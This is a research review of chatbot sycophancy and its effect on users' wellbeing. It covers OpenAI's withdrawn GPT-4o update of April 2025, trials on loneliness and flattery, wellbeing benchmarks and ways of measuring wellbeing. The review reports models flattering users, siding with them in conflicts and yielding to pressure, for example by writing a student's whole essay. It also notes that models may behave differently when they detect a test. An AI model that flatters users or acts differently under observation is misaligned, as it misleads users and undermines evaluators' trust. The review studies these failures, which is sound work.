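A chatbot can win people's approval through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an extremely sycophantic version of its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes what went wrong. During one stage of training, software scores a model's answers using several reward signals, and the model changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

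Ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people rate advice before they know how it turned out. A user told that their weak business plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up that afternoon and lose their savings six months later, and the training data won't include the loss.

OpenAI's product tests then failed to catch the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers made many versions of the update and tried a handful on users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong and did too much to keep the conversation going. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released HH on 25 April because the users who tried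 it had liked it.

Users soon complained. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

User ratings were part of the training objective and helped make the model more sycophantic. Product test results, including whether users returned daily, made the sycophantic version look like the best one to launch. Neither account says that OpenAI trained the model to maximise the time people spent with it.

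The version that OpenAI restored was also too agreeable, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, since some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would have been about 560,000 people. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but neither estimate shows whether ChatGPT was the cause.

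### Does heavy chatbot use make people lonely?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

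People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end of the study, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for scores at the start. But participants chose how much to use it. Someone whose closest friend moves away partway through the study may become lonelier and so talk to ChatGPT more. The MIT Media Lab therefore describes the link as a correlation rather than proof of cause and effect.

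On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers can't rule out other causes, such as holidays or the time of year.

The trial provides better evidence for comparing versions of the chatbot, because participants were randomly assigned to them. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. Yet after adjusting for time spent, the expressive voice group was slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than the text group. Longer use is therefore not a reliable sign of harm either, although the advantages of voice faded among the heaviest users.

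### What flattery does to people's judgement and relationships

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community decided that they had. The models took the user's side in 51% of these cases.

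They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were more convinced afterwards that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Still, they trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again.

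In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compares agreement with criticism rather than with a neutral response. Some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves, perhaps wrongly, since the conflicts were ambiguous. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

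In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared sycophantic AI with a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. A second step removed any leftover flattery from the neutral chatbot's answers. In their longest study, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, the neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks.

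People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and did not feel significantly less understood by them. But while the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, the gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The researchers' analysis suggests that this narrower gap accounts for much of the lower satisfaction, as if the chatbot had raised the standard by which people judged their friends.

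This is better evidence about flattery than the experiment with the critical chatbot, but the effect was small and the study lasted only three weeks. The researchers also chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so flattery could do more damage than in an ordinary conversation. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, and the satisfaction result compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one, so it doesn't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot.

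In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels. Asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality may therefore do little to reduce sycophancy.

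Both groups of researchers made their chatbots by giving GPT-4o special instructions. Their results show the effects flattery can have, but newer models may flatter people less. Ruan and colleagues note that there is still little research on whether using a chatbot makes people's lives better or worse than not using one.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Some existing research is encouraging. In a week-long experiment described in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot than before it. On most days they were also less lonely after the session than people in a control group. Loneliness fell in the control group too, so the chatbot can't account for the whole decline over the week. The analysis also excluded people who dropped out, who may have found the chatbot less helpful.

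The best evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot designed for treatment. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of Therabot with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, or were at high risk of one. Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%, much more than in a group waiting for access. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the chatbot's advice and how much from getting any attention at all. The researchers also monitored conversations for safety, which ordinary chatbot companies don't do in the same way. Still, the trial shows that some people with serious problems can benefit from talking to an AI.

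### When return visits show value

OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports this argument. In it, a user's impulsive side can prolong a visit, but their considered side decides whether to start one, so a return visit is better evidence of value than a long session. A student who comes back every week for help with statistics has had several chances to find out whether the help works.

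The argument has limits, because return visits can show that a product is worth something without showing that a change has improved it. In the model, the user of the very moreish app gets only a fifth of the original value from each visit but still comes back, because the visit remains slightly better than the alternative. Return visits are also less reliable evidence when people open an app out of habit or because all their friends use it.

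The test of HH showed that flattery can also bring people back. After three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with the sycophantic chatbot were no happier overall than those with the neutral or challenging one, although they felt better immediately after each conversation. This weakens the argument that chatbots are good for people because they make them feel understood, though that feeling could matter a great deal to a lonely person.

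### What companies say they aim for

OpenAI's first statement about the withdrawn update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described ChatGPT's goal as helping people "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". The company also calls its aim "healthy engagement". In January 2026, when it announced plans to test advertising in ChatGPT, it repeated that it doesn't optimise for time spent. Advertising makes this promise harder to keep, because people who use a product longer can see more adverts.

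Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told OpenAI employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set the more conventional goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This goal is compatible with the promise about time, since someone who visits for two minutes every day adds to daily users but hardly to total time. But daily return was also one of the measures on which HH had done well.

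Other companies have described similar ambitions. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because they benefit and not because they feel compelled to. After buying Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk said it should aim for "unregretted" user time. That is close to counting only the minutes people are glad they spent, which would be a much better target than total minutes. To use it, a company has to ask people whether they regret their time, and outsiders need to see the answers to know whether it has succeeded.

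### Courts and laws on addictive design

In the United States, a law known as Section 230 protects online platforms from most claims about what their users post. People who believe social media harmed them have therefore begun to sue over the design of the apps, including endless scrolling and autoplay. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it showed that a jury could hold companies responsible for how they design their apps.

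Some states have also restricted personalised feeds. A California law passed in 2024 requires companies to get a parent's consent before giving children what it calls addictive feeds, which recommend posts based on a user's past behaviour. New York passed a similar law the same year. The technology trade group NetChoice challenged California's law, arguing that it violates free speech, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand while the case continued.

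The European Union has gone further by examining how design affects users of all ages. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act. The Commission objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and said TikTok had not properly assessed how these could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. TikTok rejected the finding.

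In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, to proceed over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not establish how far a company is responsible for what its chatbot writes.

A California law on companion chatbots took effect the same month. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break. These rules may prevent some of the worst harm, but they don't stop a company from launching whichever version brings the most teenagers back each day.

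## How can an AI system's effect on its users' wellbeing be measured and improved?

To launch the version of its chatbot that is best for users, a company first has to identify it. Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo set out an early plan for this in a 2024 essay for The Gradient. They suggest measuring what a model can do, how it behaves in particular situations, how people use it, and how it affects them.

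To measure a tutoring model's effect on pupils' autonomy, for example, developers could test whether it can judge a pupil's skill and whether it then asks questions instead of giving answers. They could also survey pupils about which tasks they give the model, and find out whether those pupils feel more capable a year later. Lehman and Ngo want evidence connecting each step to the next, because good behaviour in a test matters only if it makes a difference to people.

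The methods below run from the furthest from real effects to the closest.

| Method | What researchers observe | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading replies | A model's answer to a fixed question | How models differ on the same question | What happens later in the conversation or in the user's life |
| Simulated users | A model's conversation with an AI playing a user | Whether good behaviour survives pressure | How a real person would respond |
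| User surveys | What people say about their lives | Whether users are doing well or badly | Whether the AI is the reason |
| Randomised trials with follow-up | People assigned to different AI systems, or to none | Whether the AI caused a change | Effects slower than the trial, or on people outside it |

### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

The Flourishing AI Benchmark grades single AI replies on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) takes the first six from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. It adds faith as the seventh, although VanderWeele treats religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a part of it. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, directed the research.

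The first version had 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters had a fixed correct answer, and many of those came from professional exams or older AI tests. The rest were open questions, such as how to allocate retirement savings. AI judges, each told to act as an expert in one dimension, graded the open answers with a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the advice was actionable. Answers that were harmful or declined to help scored zero.

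Each dimension has three scores. The first is the share of fixed-answer questions the model got right, and the second is the quality of its answers to the dimension's own open questions. The third covers its answers to other dimensions' questions when they are relevant to this dimension. For example, if a reply about retirement savings suggests talking to family members first, the relationships judge grades it too.

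The benchmark combines the three components, and then the seven dimensions, with a geometric mean:

overall score = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₇)^(1/7).

Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one area could not mask weakness in another, but it prevents this only when a score is very low. OpenAI's o3 led the first round with 72, from dimension scores of 87, 79, 43, 88, 68, 66 and 83. The ordinary average is 73.4 and the geometric mean is 71.6, so using the geometric mean lowered the overall score by less than two points, despite the 43 in faith. If the faith score had been 1, the geometric mean would have fallen to about 42.

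Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) gives the latest results, covering 36 models tested by June. The top models, including GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 83 or 84, below the 90 that Hilliard and colleagues had set as a "somewhat arbitrary" threshold for good performance. Gloo also runs a Christian version of the test, in which the judges look for biblical grounding and theological coherence.

| Dimension | Average, July 2025 | Average, June 2026 | Average, June 2026, Christian version |
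|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 58 | 70 | 61 |
| Relationships | 67 | 84 | 75 |
| Happiness | 65 | 82 | 66 |
| Meaning | 56 | 74 | 59 |
| Health | 72 | 81 | 75 |
| Finances | 81 | 84 | 72 |
| Faith | 35 | 80 | 50 |

The rise in scores since 2025 is weak evidence that models became better for people, because the test changed along with the models. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) describes a set of only 807 questions. Scores can also change for unclear reasons when the test stays the same. GPT-5.1 answered 83% of the fixed-answer character questions correctly in December 2025 and 37% in June 2026. Gloo accepts that these questions remain a problem.

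Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the judges, got only 6% of the character questions right in the first round, although guessing among the four options would give about 25%. Something other than moral knowledge, perhaps the format of the answers, probably affected the result.

The Christian version shows how much the scores depend on which values are chosen. Its average faith score is 30 points lower, and no model scores above 78 overall. Gloo attributes this to models staying neutral on religious questions, which many users would consider a strength.

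### HumaneBench

HumaneBench, from the public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology, also grades single replies but focuses on how a chatbot treats its user. Its eight principles are to respect people's attention, give them meaningful choices, strengthen their abilities, protect their dignity and safety, foster healthy relationships, put long-term wellbeing first, be honest, and treat people fairly. Its 800 scenarios range from a teenager's worries about body image to pressure within an unhealthy relationship, according to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*.

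GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do most of the grading. People also scored some replies by hand, as *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* explains. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the overall score is an average across the principles. The separate scores are more informative, because in the average a good score for honesty can make up for a bad one for attention.

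The test runs each model three times: with its normal settings, with an instruction to put humane principles first, and with an instruction to disregard them. ForkLog reports that the 15 models behaved acceptably with their normal settings, but 10 became harmful when told to ignore people's interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well.

A real app could include that kind of instruction. A business that builds an app on someone else's model writes standing instructions that users never see, and it could use them to tell the model to keep people talking. The result shows how much protection users have against such a business, but not how often businesses do this. Every model also scored higher when told to put wellbeing first, which suggests that developers can easily improve behaviour.

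The same behaviour can help one person and harm another. In *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, Erika Anderson gives the example of a chatbot that validates users' feelings, which may comfort someone who is grieving but reinforce someone else's mistaken fears about a relationship. Anderson, who leads Building Humane Technology, acknowledges that HumaneBench tests only one exchange at a time and that benchmarks "don't show actual human impact".

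### ImpactBench and simulated users

People often press a chatbot that gives a cautious first answer. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens next, using conversations of up to six turns in which another AI model plays the user.

It has 809 criteria drawn from 26 sources, including HumaneBench and the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Of these criteria, 460 describe helpful behaviour and 349 harmful behaviour. They cover the psychological, physical and social areas of life. For each criterion, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user, with private instructions to press for a failure at certain points. GPT-5.6 Luna read the conversation and judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

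Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations (809 × 3 × 2 × 10). A model passes if it shows the helpful behaviour or avoids the harmful one. The researchers report the two pass rates separately and weight each conversation equally.

| Area | Helpful behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
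| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 62.2% | 67.6% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |

Models differed more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on both, with 75.1% for helpful behaviour and 68.4% for avoiding harm, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 59.2% and 29.8%. Ranking models on helpfulness alone would therefore hide most of the difference between them.

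The transcripts show how a model's attempts to help can end up serving users badly. One simulated user was choosing between a dull but stable job and a better one far from family. Terra began by setting out the considerations, but when the user demanded an answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." In another conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 asked a student for their own ideas, then wrote the whole essay when pressed. Gemini 3.7 Flash told a user who was upset with their sister that it was more responsive than "a flawed human conversation".

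A single-reply test would have missed all three failures, though they may not all be harmful. An adult who has asked repeatedly for a recommendation may reasonably want one, and a friend would probably give it. The case for harm is stronger with the essay, since the assignment was meant to have the student do the thinking.

The researchers checked the grading more thoroughly than most benchmark makers do. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict all three times on 82.5% of a sample of conversations. Outside experts also reviewed part of the test, and where several rated the same conversations, the AI judge agreed with the majority 83.3% of the time. But the experts covered only 18 of the 809 criteria. For one set of criteria, about intruding on a user's planning, every model showed the harmful behaviour in every conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say this result needs further checking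 before anyone attributes it to the models.

The models' roles may also conflict, because OpenAI models wrote the scenarios, judged the conversations, and took the top two places for helpfulness. The ranking might be right, but judges from several companies would make it more convincing. The order also depends on how the source benchmarks are weighted. If each counts equally, GPT-5.6 Luna drops from second to fourth place for avoiding harm.

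MIT Media Lab and its partners publish the results as an "AI Nutrition Label" that grades each model. Luna gets a B− overall but an F for promoting learning. A parent could use these grades more easily than a table of percentages. The comparison with food labels goes too far in one respect, because long-term studies connect some food ingredients to health, whereas nobody has yet shown that people who use a model with better ImpactBench grades live better lives.

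The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, so the failure rates don't estimate everyday harm either. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

### Asking users

Surveys of real users come closer to measuring the effects that matter. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for wellbeing, recommends two questionnaires that psychologists have already tested: the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. It proposes surveying volunteers again days or weeks after a conversation and also asking about the decision they discussed. By then they know how the advice turned out, which they don't when they give a thumbs-up.

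General questions can still miss a gradual loss of social connection. Ruan and colleagues point out that a person may spend fewer hours with loved ones and have fewer people to call when ill, yet feel no lonelier than before. A good survey would therefore include questions about time with loved ones, practical support and closeness as well as loneliness.

They also argue that surveys are too slow and expensive for many companies, and that these companies could supplement them with records such as sickness absence or use of mental health services. Such records are cheap but ambiguous. If more employees see a counsellor after a company adopts AI, they may be under more strain, or help may have become easier to get.

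A survey's main weakness is that it can't separate the chatbot's effect from the reasons people use it. It may also miss people who quit because the chatbot made them miserable. Following the same people over time helps to include those who quit, but isolating the chatbot's effect usually requires random assignment.

### Trials with follow-up

Published randomised trials of ordinary and flattering chatbots have mostly lasted only three or four weeks. Ruan and colleagues want more trials in which some people use no AI.

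Effects on wellbeing need to be measured directly, because advice can pass a test of its quality and persuade people to act without making them better off. In one trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 people in Britain. Some spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and others talked with it about hobbies. The advice, as graded automatically, rarely broke safety guidelines, and 75% of those who received it later said they had followed it. Yet two to three weeks afterwards, the people who received advice reported no lasting gain in wellbeing over those who had talked about hobbies.

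Longer trials need many participants if the effects are small. For a trial with two equal groups, a common rule of thumb is

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²,

where n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. Life satisfaction typically has a standard deviation of about 2 points on the scale from 0 to 10. To detect an effect of 0.2 points, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group. For an effect of 0.02 points, they need 160,000. A university could rarely afford the larger trial, but a company with a billion users could run it on a tiny fraction of them.

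Long-term effects are also hard to measure because models change faster than users' lives do. Of the 20 models that Gloo tested in December 2025, only five were still available for testing in June 2026. A year-long trial of one model might produce results after that model has been withdrawn. Researchers could instead test a design choice that carries over between versions, such as whether an AI tutor gives hints or full answers.

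Trials could also help validate the cheaper methods. If people assigned to a model with a high ImpactBench score fared better after six months than people assigned to a model with a low score, developers would have a reason to rely on the benchmark between trials.

### Return on Flourishing

A trial may find that an AI system improves people's finances but damages their friendships. Ruan and colleagues propose a measure called Return on Flourishing for deciding whether to keep such a system. They describe a person's or group's state with six scores: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Spiritual wellbeing includes non-religious meaning and purpose, and planetary wellbeing covers the natural environment.

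A weighted average turns the list into one number, F:

F = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆,

where each x is a score and the weights w add up to 1. Return on Flourishing is then

RoF = ΔF / C,

where C is the cost of the system and ΔF is the change in F compared with what would have happened without it.

A good average can hide a serious loss, so Ruan and colleagues add that a system should normally go ahead only if its return is positive, no important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance, and no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold up under other reasonable weights and methods, and the system should do at least as well as the available alternatives.

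In a hypothetical example, a company gives some of its employees an AI assistant for a year, at a cost of $300 per employee, and compares them with similar employees who don't have it. Both groups answer questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Before the trial, the company and its staff agree that no average score may fall below 6.

| Dimension | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Difference |
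|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 7.1 | 7.4 | +0.3 |
| Emotional | 6.5 | 7.1 | +0.6 |
| Financial | 6.1 | 7.0 | +0.9 |
| Relational | 6.4 | 5.5 | −0.9 |
| Spiritual | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Planetary | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Average, equal weights | 6.40 | 6.55 | +0.15 |

The average rises by 0.15 points, so the return is 0.15/300, or half a point per $1,000. But the assistant fails because the relational score is below 6. Colleagues may have stopped asking one another for help. A geometric mean would not have revealed the low relational score, since it also rises, from 6.39 to 6.52. The gain also depends on the weights, and disappears if relationships count twice as much as each other dimension. The company would have to redesign the system, perhaps by keeping some work in teams, and test it again.

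The threshold is the most useful part of the proposal, but it would allow a fall from 9 to 6.1, which most people would consider a serious loss. It would be sensible to also limit the size of any fall. The ratio can be misleading too, because a $1 app that raises F by 0.01 has a return 20 times as high as the assistant's but hardly changes anyone's life.

Ruan and colleagues say the framework is untested. They have not calibrated its weights with data or run a field trial, and they propose pilots in businesses as the next step.

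### The IEEE 7010 standard

An older standard, IEEE 7010, gives companies a procedure, but no formula, for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human wellbeing. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published it as a recommended practice in 2020. Daniel Schiff and colleagues describe it in *IEEE 7010* (2020).

Developers begin by identifying and consulting the system's users and others it might affect. They then choose indicators from twelve domains, including life satisfaction, mood, health, work, community and the environment. They plan how to collect the data, gather it before and after launch, use the results to change the system, and repeat the process. For a delivery company's route-planning software, developers might track drivers' stress and injuries, as well as residents' complaints about traffic.

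The standard's breadth is an advantage over chatbot benchmarks, which consider only the user. But it is voluntary and sets no pass mark. A company could complete the assessment, find that drivers were worse off, and still launch the software.

### Putting wellbeing into training

Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend, and much of it concerns preventing harm. Ruan and colleagues summarise *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) as arguing that developers should also design and judge AI by how well it supports human and ecological flourishing, in ways that allow for different values and let users direct it. If a lonely newcomer to a city asks for company, a model could avoid harm by being friendly and not claiming to love them. Under positive alignment, it would also help them meet people if they wanted to. ImpactBench includes eight criteria drawn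 from this approach, and the models showed the helpful behaviour in 60.2% of the relevant conversations.

Lehman and Ngo had already suggested how developers could improve a model's effect on users' wellbeing at each stage of training. When a model first learns from huge amounts of text, developers could include more biographies, psychology books and supportive conversations. They could then train it on examples of good responses from experts. When they reward preferred answers, they could use the judgement of counsellors or therapists alongside that of ordinary raters. The model would then learn to win the approval of these professionals too, but a therapist reading a transcript, like any other rater, doesn't know what happened to the user afterwards.

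Delayed survey answers would supply some of that information. A company could ask volunteers whether a conversation had helped them a month after it took place. It could then train a second model to predict those answers from the conversations, and use the predictions as a reward for the chatbot. Lehman and Ngo accept that nobody can wait decades for feedback, so they want researchers to find short-term measures, such as the quality of close relationships, that reliably predict long-term wellbeing.

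YouTube already uses a simpler version. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow explains that the company asks some viewers to rate videos they have watched, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model trained on these ratings predicts how other viewers would have rated the videos they watched. Viewers rate individual videos rather than their lives as a whole, but the surveys show that a large company can routinely collect and use such answers.

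Predictions from life surveys would be much less reliable, since one conversation rarely changes a life and many other things happen in a month. *Position* therefore recommends using follow-up answers for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them. Ruan and colleagues suggest a reward of the form

R = αΠ + βF,

where Π is profit, engagement or output, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. This formula has no minimum for each dimension, so a model trained on it could trade friendships for profit in the way their own decision rule forbids. They say that Return on Flourishing is not ready to serve as an automatic reward.

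### Putting wellbeing into product decisions

A company can use wellbeing data to choose between versions of an AI system without training the system on that data. One way is to keep a small random share of users on the old version as a long-run control group for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. Most product tests are shorter, so the company can mistake a burst of curiosity for lasting value or a temporary dip for a failure.

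*Notifications* (2022), by Meta's analytics team, describes a test in which Facebook sent some users fewer notifications. At first those users opened the app less. Over about a year their use recovered and then exceeded that of the comparison group, and they were more satisfied. A two-week test would have led Facebook to reject the change. A company could also measure wellbeing, which is not the same as use or satisfaction, by sending both groups a life satisfaction survey at little extra cost.

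Another option is to measure whether users reach goals they set themselves. When someone starts using a chatbot, it could ask what they want from it, such as passing a French exam or spending less time on email, and check a month later whether they are making progress. The company would judge versions of the chatbot by how many people reach their goals. This avoids choosing one theory of wellbeing for everyone, and gives more weight to what people want on reflection than to what they click on. It works less well for people who don't know what they want, and a company could improve its figures by steering users towards easy goals.

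There is good evidence that some people want help limiting their use of apps. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave smartphone users a tool for limiting their own future use. Setting limits was optional, but the tool still reduced use of social media and similar apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. That is a large loss for a company that sells advertising.

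### What it has cost companies

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook had cut the time people spent on it by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%, partly by showing fewer viral videos. He cited research suggesting that passive watching was worse for wellbeing than contact with friends. Facebook's revenue still grew by 37% that year, though it might have grown faster without the change. The company published no figures on whether its users' lives improved as a result.

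Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel describe another case in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020). Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict the answers, and showed people fewer of the "bad" posts. The change worked, but people opened Facebook less often, so the company adopted a weaker version that let more of the unwanted posts through but didn't reduce visits.

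Chatbot companies have published much less. OpenAI, for example, has published no estimate of whether its safer version of ChatGPT reduced use. No large chatbot company appears to have released a trial of how a change made for users' wellbeing affected both users' lives and the company's revenue. The companies have the users and data to run one, and the Facebook cases suggest that such changes can lead to anything from a lasting loss of use to a small gain.

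## What would AI policy look like if it were judged by wellbeing?

Governments buy AI systems for hospitals and benefit offices, subsidise data centres and write the rules for employers. They could judge each of these decisions by its effect on people's lives, without waiting for AI companies to publish trials. They would first have to decide what to measure and how to weigh a loss of wellbeing against a saving of money. A group of UN experts has proposed a list of measures, and the British Treasury has put a monetary value on life satisfaction.

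### The UN's 31 indicators

In 2024 the UN's member states asked for a short list of indicators to complement GDP. The Secretary-General appointed 14 experts, the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, to draw it up. Their report, *Counting What Counts*, published in May 2026, groups 31 indicators into four components.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles (peace, human rights, respect for the planet) | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
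| Current wellbeing | 14 | Disposable income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, poverty, women's hourly pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, young people without work or training, natural resources |

The experts compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, which eventually raised average incomes but came with decades of "living standards that stagnated for many" and worsening working conditions. They think AI may follow the same pattern. Since it could bring both much faster productivity growth and mass unemployment, they conclude that judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "would be myopic".

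The comparison is fair, but the indicators would have missed some of what British workers lost. None of them covers paid working hours or how much control people have over their work, so they would not have shown the rise to 3,200 hours a year or the weavers' loss of independence. The experts acknowledge that their measure of digital skills doesn't show who benefits from new technology and who is at risk, and that the indicators don't fully cover mental health.

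Many of the figures also arrive late. In early 2026 the latest data on healthy life expectancy were from 2021, and those on air pollution in cities were from 2019. Fewer than half of countries measure the time people spend on unpaid care, and those countries do so once every five years on average. A government that judged an AI system by these figures might learn about its effects only after a newer system had replaced it.

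### The dispute over a headline number

A table of 31 figures can't show whether a country is better off overall when some improve and others get worse. GDP has the advantage of being a single number, and people the experts consulted warned that it could remain the default if the alternative was complicated. The experts still could not agree on a headline number, but they described two possibilities. One adjusts household income for inequality. The other makes the same adjustment and also lowers the result if health, the environment or another part of life falls short of a benchmark. Benczur (2026), a researcher at the European Commission, lists life satisfaction as another option.

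The difficulty is that any such number contains a judgement about what matters. For example, a simple way to adjust income for inequality is

adjusted income = y × (1 − G) / (1 − G₀),

where y is average income, G is the country's Gini coefficient and G₀ is a fixed reference value, here 0.35. Suppose AI raises average income from $40,000 to $44,000 and the Gini coefficient from 0.40 to 0.46. Adjusted income then falls slightly, from about $36,900 to $36,600, although ordinary income has risen by 10%. If the formula gave inequality half as much weight, adjusted income would rise. Economists can calculate either version, but they can't settle which one a country ought to use.

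Governments are divided too. In September the UN circulated a paper based on more than 160 submissions from governments, researchers and other groups, some of which favour no headline number, others a few and others a single index (United Nations, 2026). Spain and Malaysia, which lead the talks, restarted them on 10 November with a plan to hold consultations and then negotiate a General Assembly resolution. The resolution would not be binding, but it could give governments a common list to report against. Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics.

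### Testing one AI policy against the indicators

Suppose a government is deciding whether to use AI to process claims for disability benefits. The system would help people fill in forms and would draft decisions for officials to check. The government introduces the system in half of its benefit offices, chosen by lottery, and compares the two groups after a year.

| UN indicator | Could the government attribute a change to the AI system? |
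|---|---|
| Satisfaction with public services | Yes, by surveying claimants at both groups of offices |
| Disposable income | Yes for claimants, using payment records |
| Experience of discrimination | Yes, if it surveys enough claimants from each minority |
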